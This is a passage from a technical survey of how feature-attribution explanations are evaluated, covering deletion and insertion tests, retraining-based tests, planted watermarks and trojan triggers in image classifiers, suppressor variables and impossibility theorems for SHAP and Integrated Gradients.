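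In the example of the coin flip recorded twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, scrambling $x_1$ makes the model $f(x) = x_1$ wrong half the time. A model retrained without $x_1$ learns to use $x_2$ and makes no mistakes. Both results are correct, but only the first is about $f$, because retraining produces a different model.

Testing the trained model can also grade a single explanation, whereas ROAR can only process large sets of explanations at once, as Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) note in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that such a test, unlike a comparison with human judgement, doesn't require assuming that the model works the way people do.

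### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the deletion test a general form. They sort small regions of an image from most to least relevant, overwrite them one after another, and record the classifier's score for its original answer at each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

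$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all the images. A good ranking makes the score fall early, which gives a large area.

The regions measured 9 by 9 pixels, and Samek and colleagues overwrote 100 of them, or 15.7% of each image, with random values. On three image collections, the best method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Gradient maps from a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, at first did better than random on test images from that collection but did worse than random on a different one, SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that derivatives are unreliable in parts of the input space where the network has not been properly trained. Distribution shift can therefore make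 an explanation unreliable even before any pixels are deleted.

Petsiuk and colleagues plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. The area under this curve is the deletion score, and a lower score is better. Their insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

A toy model shows how the scores work. Suppose that a classifier reads the three words "superb", "moving" and "film", and gives the probability that a review is positive as

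$$f = 0.5 + 0.3\,a + 0.1\,b,$$

where $a$ is 1 if "superb" is present and 0 if it is missing, and $b$ does the same for "moving". The word "film" has no effect. The table compares the correct order with its reverse, using the average height of each curve as the area.

| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
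| superb, moving, film | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.775 |
| film, moving, superb | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.625 |

The AOPC of the correct order is 0.9 − 0.625 = 0.275. Wang and Wang prove that inserting words in one order always gives the same score as deleting them in the opposite order, if both tests use the same fill value.

In practice the fill values often differ. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that a fill can itself create evidence. For example, the classifier may classify an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore inserted pixels into a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often use the surroundings of a small blurred region to infer what it contained.

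### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Researchers who work on text usually remove words in a few large steps. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call an explanation plausible if it agrees with these passages, and they measure faithfulness separately. For a model $m$, an input $x$, a predicted class $j$ and a set of selected words $r$, the two measures are

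$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the selected words are kept, so lower is better. In the toy review, selecting "superb" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.3 and a sufficiency of 0.1, while selecting "film" gives 0 and 0.4. To grade a whole ranking, Hase and colleagues average the results for the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim these were the best possible measures, and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

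All these tests use only the order of the features or the choice of a top group. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), uses the scores themselves. It treats the scores $\phi$ as a prediction of how far the output will fall after a random change $I$ to the input, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

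Suppose that $I$ removes one of the three words, each with equal probability. The scores (0.3, 0.1, 0) predict every fall exactly, so their infidelity is zero. Doubling them to (0.6, 0.2, 0) keeps the ranking the same but produces errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and an infidelity of about 0.033. Infidelity depends on which changes the tester includes in $I$, so that choice is part of the definition of a good explanation.

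In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a way to check saliency maps without deleting any input features. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains the network should change when the network does. Plain gradients passed, but Guided Backprop gave nearly the same maps with the upper layers randomised, so those maps could not be explaining what the upper layers had learned. The check can only rule methods out, because a formula that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also change with them and pass.

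### Distribution shift and a reply to it

Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests all run the model on inputs with missing features. Such inputs are usually absent from the training data, so a fall in accuracy may come from their unfamiliarity rather than from the loss of the features. ROAR retrains the model for this reason.

Hase and colleagues reject this argument in its usual form. They write that with a single trained model, the cause of the fall is clear, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed. A model that had learned to handle missing features might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model.

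They still object to ordinary deletion tests, because people expect an explanation to show how the model has learned to treat features as evidence. Suppose somebody trains BERT, a language model, to judge the sentiment of single words, and then explains each judgement by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. That output comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings, so the explanation, and any score that uses the same replacement, partly reflects them too.

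People who make this argument accept that the model really does respond to the gap in that way, so it is stronger than simply objecting that the input is unfamiliar. Whether it counts against a test depends on the user's purpose. An engineer who wants to know what a deployed classifier will do when a sensor fails needs its actual response to the missing reading, including any part that comes from the random seed.

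### Models trained to accept missing inputs

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including inputs with missing words in training. For each example in a batch, they add a copy with the same label and most of its words removed at random. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact inputs by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on inputs with words removed by up to 22.9 points. Before this change, zeroing a word's vector could lower accuracy by ten points more than replacing the word with the mask token. Afterwards, the differences between removal methods almost vanished.

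The special training changed the scores that explanations received. One comparison used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to test LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, against Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always produce the same prediction. On sufficiency, where lower is better, Anchors scored 11.93 points and LIME 20.00 with ordinary models. With the specially trained models, LIME did better, scoring 27.08 to Anchors' 30.96. The same deletion-style test can therefore rank explanation methods differently on an ordinary model than on one trained for the test.

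Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT whose original training already included a mask token, on 16 classification datasets. They left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. Performance on intact text did not drop, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial datasets.

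They also checked whether the masked inputs had become familiar to the network, as earlier studies had assumed. For each masked test input, they used a statistical test to compare the network's internal activity with its activity on randomly masked validation data. Inputs masked according to an explanation passed consistently only after the special fine-tuning. They acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the inputs are familiar, but a failure would have been a clear warning that they weren't.

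They then measured the area between each method's curve and the random curve, in percentage points, on a dataset of film-review sentences. Leave-one-out, which masks one word at a time and records the change in the model's output, scored 51.6. Plain gradients scored 12.2, and gradient times input scored −3.7, worse than random. Leave-one-out performs almost the same operation as the test, so its higher score is weak evidence that it explains the model better in general.

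Integrated Gradients scored 31.8 with signed attributions and 13.7 with their absolute values. Keeping negative scores hurts a method under ROAR but helps it when the model isn't retrained, because the features with negative scores stay in the input and push the model towards the wrong label, which lowers its performance further.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth use a more limited version for images. They train a classifier on images with one patch deleted, then delete one patch at a time and correlate the fall in the output with the patch's attribution score. This keeps the test images close to the training data, but it misses effects that appear when several patches are deleted together.

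### The 2026 definition and what it costs

A definition published in August 2026 turns this remedy into a requirement. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, work at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models. They call an attribution faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions, and only under two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict the effect of each intervention on the output to within a tolerance $\xi$:

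$$\big|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y\big| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the measured change in the raw score of output $y$, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the attribution implies. The infidelity metric averages the square of nearly the same error. The second condition, validity, requires that training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them. Painting pixels grey is therefore not a valid test of an ordinary classifier.

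Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, so it meets the second condition for masking. They define a word's score as the change in output when a mask replaces that word, so the first condition holds automatically for single words. It is a real test only for other interventions, such as masking several words together, where the combined effect may differ from the sum of the individual effects.

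The extra computing and loss of accuracy from training on masked text look moderate. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Its design also includes a layer of labelled concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on masked text.

The restriction on which models one can test matters more. Most classifiers and language models in use did not learn to treat a mask as a missing input, so the definition rules out the usual tests for them without supplying others. A developer can fine-tune such a model to handle masked inputs, but this produces a new model, which was the objection to ROAR. The objection is weaker here because there is only one new model and the developer can deploy it, so people use the same model that was explained and tested. An outside auditor cannot do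 this when explaining a model that someone else has already deployed.

Training with gaps can also change what a model relies on. In the coin-flip example, a model that sometimes trains without $x_1$ must learn to use $x_2$ instead. Deleting $x_1$ alone then has no effect on this model's predictions, although it does affect those of $f(x) = x_1$. Training on random subsets of the features pushes a model towards the best prediction from whatever features remain, which is close to the definition of data information. The test still measures one model's reliance, but that reliance now follows the information in the data more closely.

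### Searching for the best deletion score

Even if a model handles gaps well, a ranking can score highly without any theory of explanation. A deletion score depends only on the order of the features, so one can search for the order that scores best. Wang and Wang did this with a method called TRACE. They divided each image into 49 square patches, started with one deletion order, and repeatedly swapped two patches. They generally kept swaps that improved the score and occasionally accepted a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Finding the best order is computationally intractable in general, but with 16 patches they could calculate a bound on the best possible score, and the search came very close to that bound.

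They scored each order by deleting the least important patches first, then the most important first, and subtracting the area under the second curve from the area under the first. For a ResNet-18 classifier with black as the fill, TRACE scored 31.69. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer, scored highest of the eight attribution methods at 16.24, and Integrated Gradients scored 10.28. TRACE also scored far higher than these methods on the other five networks tested.

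A steep fall in probability can also mislead. Wang and Wang first looked only for the deletion order that made the probability fall fastest. The patches at the end of that order should have been unimportant, yet the probability also fell quickly when they deleted those patches first. They had partly found ways to make the image unfamiliar to the model. The problem was worst with small patches. With large ones, black and blurred fills gave similar scores, which suggests that using large patches can reduce distribution shift without retraining. Wang and Wang recommend deleting large patches and either removing the least important first or combining both directions.

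Both the model and the ranking can be tuned to the test. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds a term to the training loss that shrinks as fading out high-scoring features lowers the model's output more. The deletion score then improves because the model has changed, even if the attribution formula stays the same.

Wang and Wang recommend TRACE to people who want to know exactly what deleting a feature would do. But they also observe that every metric has some explanation that maximises it, and they ask whether that explanation is the one people wanted. The gap between 16.24 and 31.69 measures how wrong Grad-CAM is about the network only if importance means position in the best deletion order.

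### Tests on language models in 2026

Most researchers cannot retrain a large language model for every ranking, so they test the model they have. *DeltaTrace* (October 2026) ran a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using 1,243 problems in retrieval, question answering and mathematics. The test replaces the highest-ranked words of the prompt with an end-of-sequence marker in 20 steps. After each step, it measures the probability the model still assigns to its original response, including the reasoning. This procedure comes from image classification and has the same weakness here, because the model did not learn to read an end-of-sequence marker in the middle of a prompt as a missing word.

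Other tests remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. In the test of sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the trials. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this makes comparisons between methods unfair. For example, two methods might give three words the scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Their rankings are identical, but the test keeps an average of 1.8 words for the first method and 0.6 for the second, so the model sees more of the input when the first method is tested.

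The effect was large on real data. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores received 0.132 for sufficiency, where higher is better in this version, and beat every established method in the comparison. Integrated Gradients received 0.089. Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

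$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as one would hope, but on comprehensiveness they still did better on average than several established methods. Huang and Chan's new method came first on comprehensiveness, and no method dominated on sufficiency. The correction equalises how much text the model receives, but the test still blanks out words by setting their vectors to zero, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text.

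In an experiment from October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*) changed a model's internal features instead of its words. They applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-2 Small. This second network re-expresses the model's internal activity as many features, few of which are active at once. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from these features, and used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to a probe's output. To measure actual effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2, which is called steering, and recorded how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

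Across 116 features, the SHAP ranking had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the measured effects for a linear probe, and 0.279 for a probe with a hidden layer. Integrated Gradients did about as well. These correlations are statistically reliable but weak, accounting for only about 7 or 8% of the variation in the ranks. None of the three methods correlated reliably with the direction of the effect, meaning whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's raw weights did much better, with a correlation of 0.410. For the probe with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed with one another far more closely than with the measured effects, with correlations between methods of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement among methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

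The experiment is less damaging to SHAP than it appears, because the SHAP scores explained a probe, while the experiment measured effects on GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses the next word, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately, because people who study such features want to learn about the language model. But if an explanation is about one trained model, a direct test of these SHAP scores would have measured each feature's effect on the probe.

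## The case for building a ground truth: planted features and known models

Because nobody knows which features a natural model uses, some researchers prefer to create cases where they do know. They insert a feature into the data and arrange the training so that the model has to depend on it, or they generate the data from a formula they chose. They can then compare an attribution ranking directly with the features known to matter.

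This comparison depends on a guarantee that the model uses the planted feature, and ideally nothing else. A feature can predict the label without the model using it. Suppose a cancer centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its X-rays, and its patients have cancer more often than those of a general hospital. A network trained on images from both places could use the timestamp, but it could also ignore it and rely on the tissue, as doctors do.

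### A watermark that the model cannot do without

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this problem by spoiling the other evidence. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. On average, a classifier that looks only at the original content can then be right no more often than

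$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

They then alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to all the positive ones. If $r$ is 0.8 and a model reaches 95% accuracy on a large test set, it must be using the watermark. If $r$ is 0.5, the labels are coin flips and only the watermark can help predict them.

A model can also learn from the absence of a mark. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, an empty top edge is good evidence for "negative". Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to any pixel that one of the alterations could have changed as correct. A method's grade is the share of its total absolute attribution that falls on these pixels. With $r = 0.5$ and a nearly perfect model, they expect a share close to 100%.

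In one study, researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, each on images with one of five alterations: blurring, a change of brightness, a shift of hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently gave the altered region nearly all the credit. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit in altered regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have placed about 40%. Most methods' maps also changed little during training, even as rising accuracy showed that the networks relied increasingly on the alteration.

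A similar experiment on text used 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. Every "a", "an" and "the" was changed to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using these articles. People often read a model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as importance scores. Here the articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight and made up 7.9% of the words. Other models, which first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone, picked out the articles almost perfectly, so the test could be passed.

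However, planting a feature gives a firmer guarantee about which pixels carry information about the label than about which pixels the network relies on. To judge whether part of a photograph is unusually bright, a network can compare it with the rest of the photograph. If the labels are random, the rest carries no information about the label, but changing it could still change the network's output. An attribution method that credits those pixels would be right about the network but would score lower. This may explain some of the credit that SHAP placed outside the altered regions, although a network has less need for such a comparison when recognising a watermark.

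### Pasted objects

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) make the weaker assumption that a feature matters more to one model than to another, without claiming to know how important it is. They made 100,000 images by pasting objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

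Because they had the original scenes, they could remove an object by restoring the pixels underneath instead of filling the area with grey. This cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore assign much more importance to the object in the first network than in the second.

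Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the pixel-based methods, while Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed. Yang and Kim also checked whether the scene network's maps gave a pasted object less credit than the scenery it covered. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best. In a third test, they added a dog-like pattern optimised to leave the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave the pattern much more credit than the original pixels in over 80% of the images. Plain gradients did well on the last two tests but poorly on the first, so the tests ranked the methods differently even though the right answer was partly known.

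Another series of scene networks was trained on images with a dog in every image of some scene classes and in none of the others. Yang and Kim expected the dog to matter less as it appeared in more classes. Zhou and colleagues object that such a network could recognise scenes from the background alone and never use the dog. The measurements partly answer this objection. When only bamboo forests contained a dog, the network recognised 97% of them with the dog and 78% without it, so it did use the dog. But the difference stayed between 14 and 21 percentage points with dogs in one to six of the ten classes, and nearly vanished with dogs in seven or more. These figures do not support the expectation that a good method's scores should fall steadily with each added class.

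### Trojans

A trojan, or backdoor, is a chosen wrong answer that a network is deliberately trained to give whenever a certain trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier and used the ones triggered by small image patches to compare 16 attribution methods. A smiley face patch, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The patches appeared in random places, and their blurred borders kept the network from simply responding to sharp edges.

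Each method was applied to 100 images containing a trigger, on two networks, and its attribution map was correlated with a mask that was 1 on the trigger patch and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, consistently did better than an edge detector that ignores the network. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, beat the edge detector on average, but only modestly.

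These results show that most of the methods are poor at outlining a trigger, but the methods may still be right about the network, because nobody knows which parts of the smiley face it uses. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in images of 224 by 224, about 8% of the area. If the network used only a quarter of the patch, a map that marked exactly that quarter would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the mask. Some of the trojans also worked only on one kind of image. A green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans but was not meant to affect other objects, so a complete explanation of that error would have to include the wallet too.

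*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of the highlighted pixels as well as their position. Yang and colleagues take an image with a trigger and replace its top-ranked pixels with those from the same image without the trigger. If the ranking found the trigger, the network should return to the answer it gave without the trigger. This is a deletion test with an unusually good fill value, because the replacement pixels come from the real image. It also keeps the model fixed, which Yang and colleagues count as an advantage over ROAR.

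With the trigger blended into CIFAR-10 images at half strength, the network gave the planted answer on every triggered test image. Its accuracy on clean images was 92.8%, compared with 94.3% for a normal network. Of the nine attribution methods tested, those that used gradients, or integrated them along a path, generally located the trigger better than those that used coarse activation maps, such as Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad was one of the two best.

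The comparison depended partly on how Yang and colleagues processed the scores. Methods based on plain gradients consistently did better when they ignored the scores' signs, and Yang and colleagues used the benchmark itself to help choose settings for each family of methods. They left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP, citing reliability and computational demands, so their results neither confirm nor contradict occlusion's success in the earlier trojan test.

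### Tables generated from a formula

With artificial tables, researchers can specify how every column affects the label. The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* has three tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. Only the first five or six columns matter, and the rest are noise. In the linear task, each class has a score that is a weighted sum of five columns, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding a little noise. The true importance of column $j$ for a row of class $c$ is its share of that class's score, measured from the column's average:

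$$\text{truth}_j = \frac{|W_{c,j}(x_j-\bar x_j)|}{\sum_{l}|W_{c,l}(x_l-\bar x_l)|}$$

The other two tasks use curves such as $\sin(x_0)+x_1^2$ and products such as $x_0x_1+x_2$. For these, the benchmark replaces the weight with the slope of the true formula at that row.

The paper also introduces an attribution method with the same name, AGOP-IxG. It multiplies each column's distance from its average by a gradient, after filtering out directions in which the network's gradients are usually small. The table compares the method's results on the artificial data with its ROAR results on the real income and credit-card data. The first three columns of figures give the average rank correlation with the truth (higher is better). The last two give the area under the accuracy curve after removal and retraining (lower is better).

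| Method | Linear | Curved | Products | ROAR, incomes | ROAR, credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

AGOP-IxG ranks first on all three artificial tasks, where the important features are known, but under ROAR it ranks last on the income data and third on the credit-card data. LIME ranks last on two of the artificial tasks but first on the credit-card data. Integrated Gradients ranks no higher than third on any artificial task but first on the income data.

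This is weak evidence against ROAR, because the scores on real data are so close. The best and worst methods differ by 0.0065 on incomes and 0.0091 on credit cards. The comparison also has no random ranking, so it doesn't show whether any method beats chance. *AGOP-IxG* attributes the mismatch to the tests' different purposes, since the artificial tasks test the explanation of each row, while this version of ROAR averages the scores into one ranking for the whole table. But the data changed as well as the test. Running ROAR on the artificial tables would help show which change caused the mismatch.

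The ground truth in the first three columns is also open to some dispute. It describes the formula that generated the labels, but the attribution methods explain a network trained on those labels. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training rows even though random noise had changed some of the labels, so it must have memorised those rows. It may have used the noise columns to do so. If it did, a method that correctly reported this would score lower, and one that filters out small gradients could score higher by leaving it out.

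Knowing the formula doesn't settle which attribution scores are correct. One example is $\sin(x_0)+x_1^2$ at $x_0=\pi/2$ and $x_1=2$, with an average of zero for both columns. The sine is at its peak, so its slope is zero, and the benchmark's ground truth gives all the credit to $x_1$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_0$ a score of 1 and $x_1$ a score of 4, the amounts they add to the total of 5. It would score worse on the benchmark for this, although its scores are a reasonable account of the same formula.

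### Suppressors: useful features that predict nothing

The choice of what "important" means matters most for suppressors, which are features that help a model although they have no relation to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A physiological marker reveals a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between them, so a model can use a patient's sex to correct for that difference.

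In numbers, let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $\rho$ be an unrelated disturbance drawn from a standard normal distribution. The two features are

$$x_1 = y + 3\rho, \qquad x_2 = \rho.$$

The model $f(x) = x_1 - 3x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly. It gives the suppressor $x_2$ a weight three times as large as that of $x_1$, the only feature related to the label. No other weights recover $y$, so the larger weight on $x_2$ is not an accident of training. Its size depends on how strongly the disturbance affects each feature.

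| Features available | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 100% |
| $x_1$ only | 63% |
| $x_2$ only | 50% |

ROAR gives the suppressor $x_2$ substantial credit, because removing it and retraining lowers accuracy by 37 points. Keep-and-retrain gives it none, because a new model trained on $x_2$ alone can only guess. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises removal tests, including ROAR, for rewarding methods that credit suppressors. But in the artificial trial by Hooker and colleagues, ROAR gave the suppressors no credit, because a retrained model didn't need them. The credit ROAR gives a suppressor therefore depends on whether the other features can replace it.

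Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for popular attribution methods on a two-feature problem and found that most of them credit the suppressor (*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*). Similarly, most of the methods in the 2021 benchmark, including SHAP and LIME, could not separate suppressors from features related to the label in artificial images.

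This counts as an error only if a rule forbids it. Under the proposed rule, the statistical association property, a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature by itself is statistically related to the label. One method that satisfies this rule in the example scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The output here equals $y$, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

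The rule matters in practice because a doctor who sees a high score for sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. An auditor who finds a large weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model may suspect discrimination when the model is using that attribute to remove the attribute's influence from another feature. In the example above, the output is statistically independent of $x_2$ even though $x_2$ has the largest weight.

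But a score of zero would mislead someone who needs to know how the model will behave. If a clerk enters $x_2$ wrongly by 1, the output shifts by 3, enough to reverse the diagnosis. The weight correctly measures the model's reliance on $x_2$. The rule also fails when features are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about the label, so the rule would not allow either to receive credit, even though together they determine the label.

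*Explainable AI needs formalization* accepts that different users need different notions of a correct explanation, but says the association property is necessary for the usual purposes, such as checking models and making scientific discoveries. The coin example counts against requiring it so generally. The property is a sensible ground truth for users looking for individual features related to the label, but not for users who want to know what the model computes.

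### Whether results on planted cases carry over

Planted features are usually simpler than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to create a strong link between trigger and response, which may make them much easier to find than real faults. Yang and Kim answer this kind of objection by arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. On this view, planted features can be used to rule out a method, even though passing the test doesn't show that the method works on natural features.

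The reply works when the test is easier in every respect, but planted tests add their own demands. Grad-CAM was among the best methods when the planted feature was an object between a third and half the size of the scene, but methods in its family were generally the weakest at locating a trigger pixel by pixel. LIME came second on the linear table and last on the other two. If results don't carry over from one planted test to another, they may not carry over to natural data either. Casper and colleagues are therefore cautious about treating failure on their benchmark as strong evidence that a tool has no value.

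The model may also solve the task in a way the designer did not intend. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds. The background matched the label perfectly, and the dataset's designers took it to be the correct explanation, but a network could reach high accuracy from either the background or the animals alone. Random labels prevent such unintended solutions but make the task less natural. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden layers of trojaned networks can also differ from those of normal ones, and they leave the effect on attribution tests to future work.

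Success on planted data also would not show that ROAR works on natural data. With random labels and a watermark, ROAR should give the right result, because once the watermark's position is blanked out in every image, no new network can be expected to do better than 50%. But it works there because the designers removed all the other evidence. In natural photographs, other features often carry the same information, and a new network can use them instead.

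Planted cases still reveal errors that other scores don't detect. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites Guidotti's experiments on models with known rules, in which explanation methods overlooked some of the relevant features. Guidotti therefore warned against relying on fidelity, which measures how closely the predictions of an explanation's simplified model match those of the original. Stefanowski adds that too few benchmark datasets have precise annotations of the expected explanation.

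Zhou and colleagues recommend a more modest use, which they call a dry run. Before explaining a real model, developers train another model that must use a known feature, and check that their attribution method finds it. A hospital worried about timestamps could plant one in its own X-rays. The result needs to carry over only from the planted timestamp to a similar real one, not to every dataset. But a dry run requires some idea of what to look for, and people most need attribution methods for the marks they haven't noticed. In the bird experiments, SHAP also found watermarks more easily when they were large.

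## The case that there is no single true ranking

With planted features, researchers know the right answer because they chose it. Three arguments challenge the assumption that a right answer also exists for a model trained on natural data and that we merely lack a way to look it up. The first is a theorem about how little we may learn from the scores of popular methods, the second concerns models that differ after retraining, and the third concerns tests that give conflicting results for the same model.

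### Scores that fit opposite models

Suppose a loan applicant uses the SHAP or Integrated Gradients score for income to predict whether a higher income would raise the model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, this prediction may be no more accurate than random guessing.

Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness: the scores $\phi_j$ add up to the change in output, here measured from the average output over a baseline $\mu$:

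$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

The baseline is usually a single reference input for Integrated Gradients and the training data for SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, it gives feature $j$ the same score it would give it in a model consisting of $f_j$ alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does the version of SHAP that fills in missing features independently. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

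For a sum of this kind, the two properties leave only one possible score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

The score depends on $f_j$ at the applicant's value and on its average over the baseline, but not on whether $f_j$ is rising or falling at the applicant's value.

Two invented models use only income, and each joins the points in the table with straight lines. The applicant's income is 10 and the baseline is 0.

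| | Output at 0 | Output at 9 | Output at 10 | Output at 11 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | −5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 5 |

Income gets a score of 0 − (−5) = 5 in both models. But a little more income raises model A's output and lowers model B's, so reading a positive score as "more income helps" is correct only for model A.

The proof generalises this construction to any two ways the model might behave close to the input. Each is extended outwards with straight lines, which are tilted until both models get the same score. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood, since otherwise tilting the lines would not change the score. The class of models must also be rich enough to contain functions that bend in this way, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

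Now suppose that somebody uses a rule to decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls with income. The rule's specificity is its chance of being right about rising models, and its sensitivity is its chance of being right about falling ones, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Because some rising model has exactly the same scores as some falling one, the rule must treat them alike, and so

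$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

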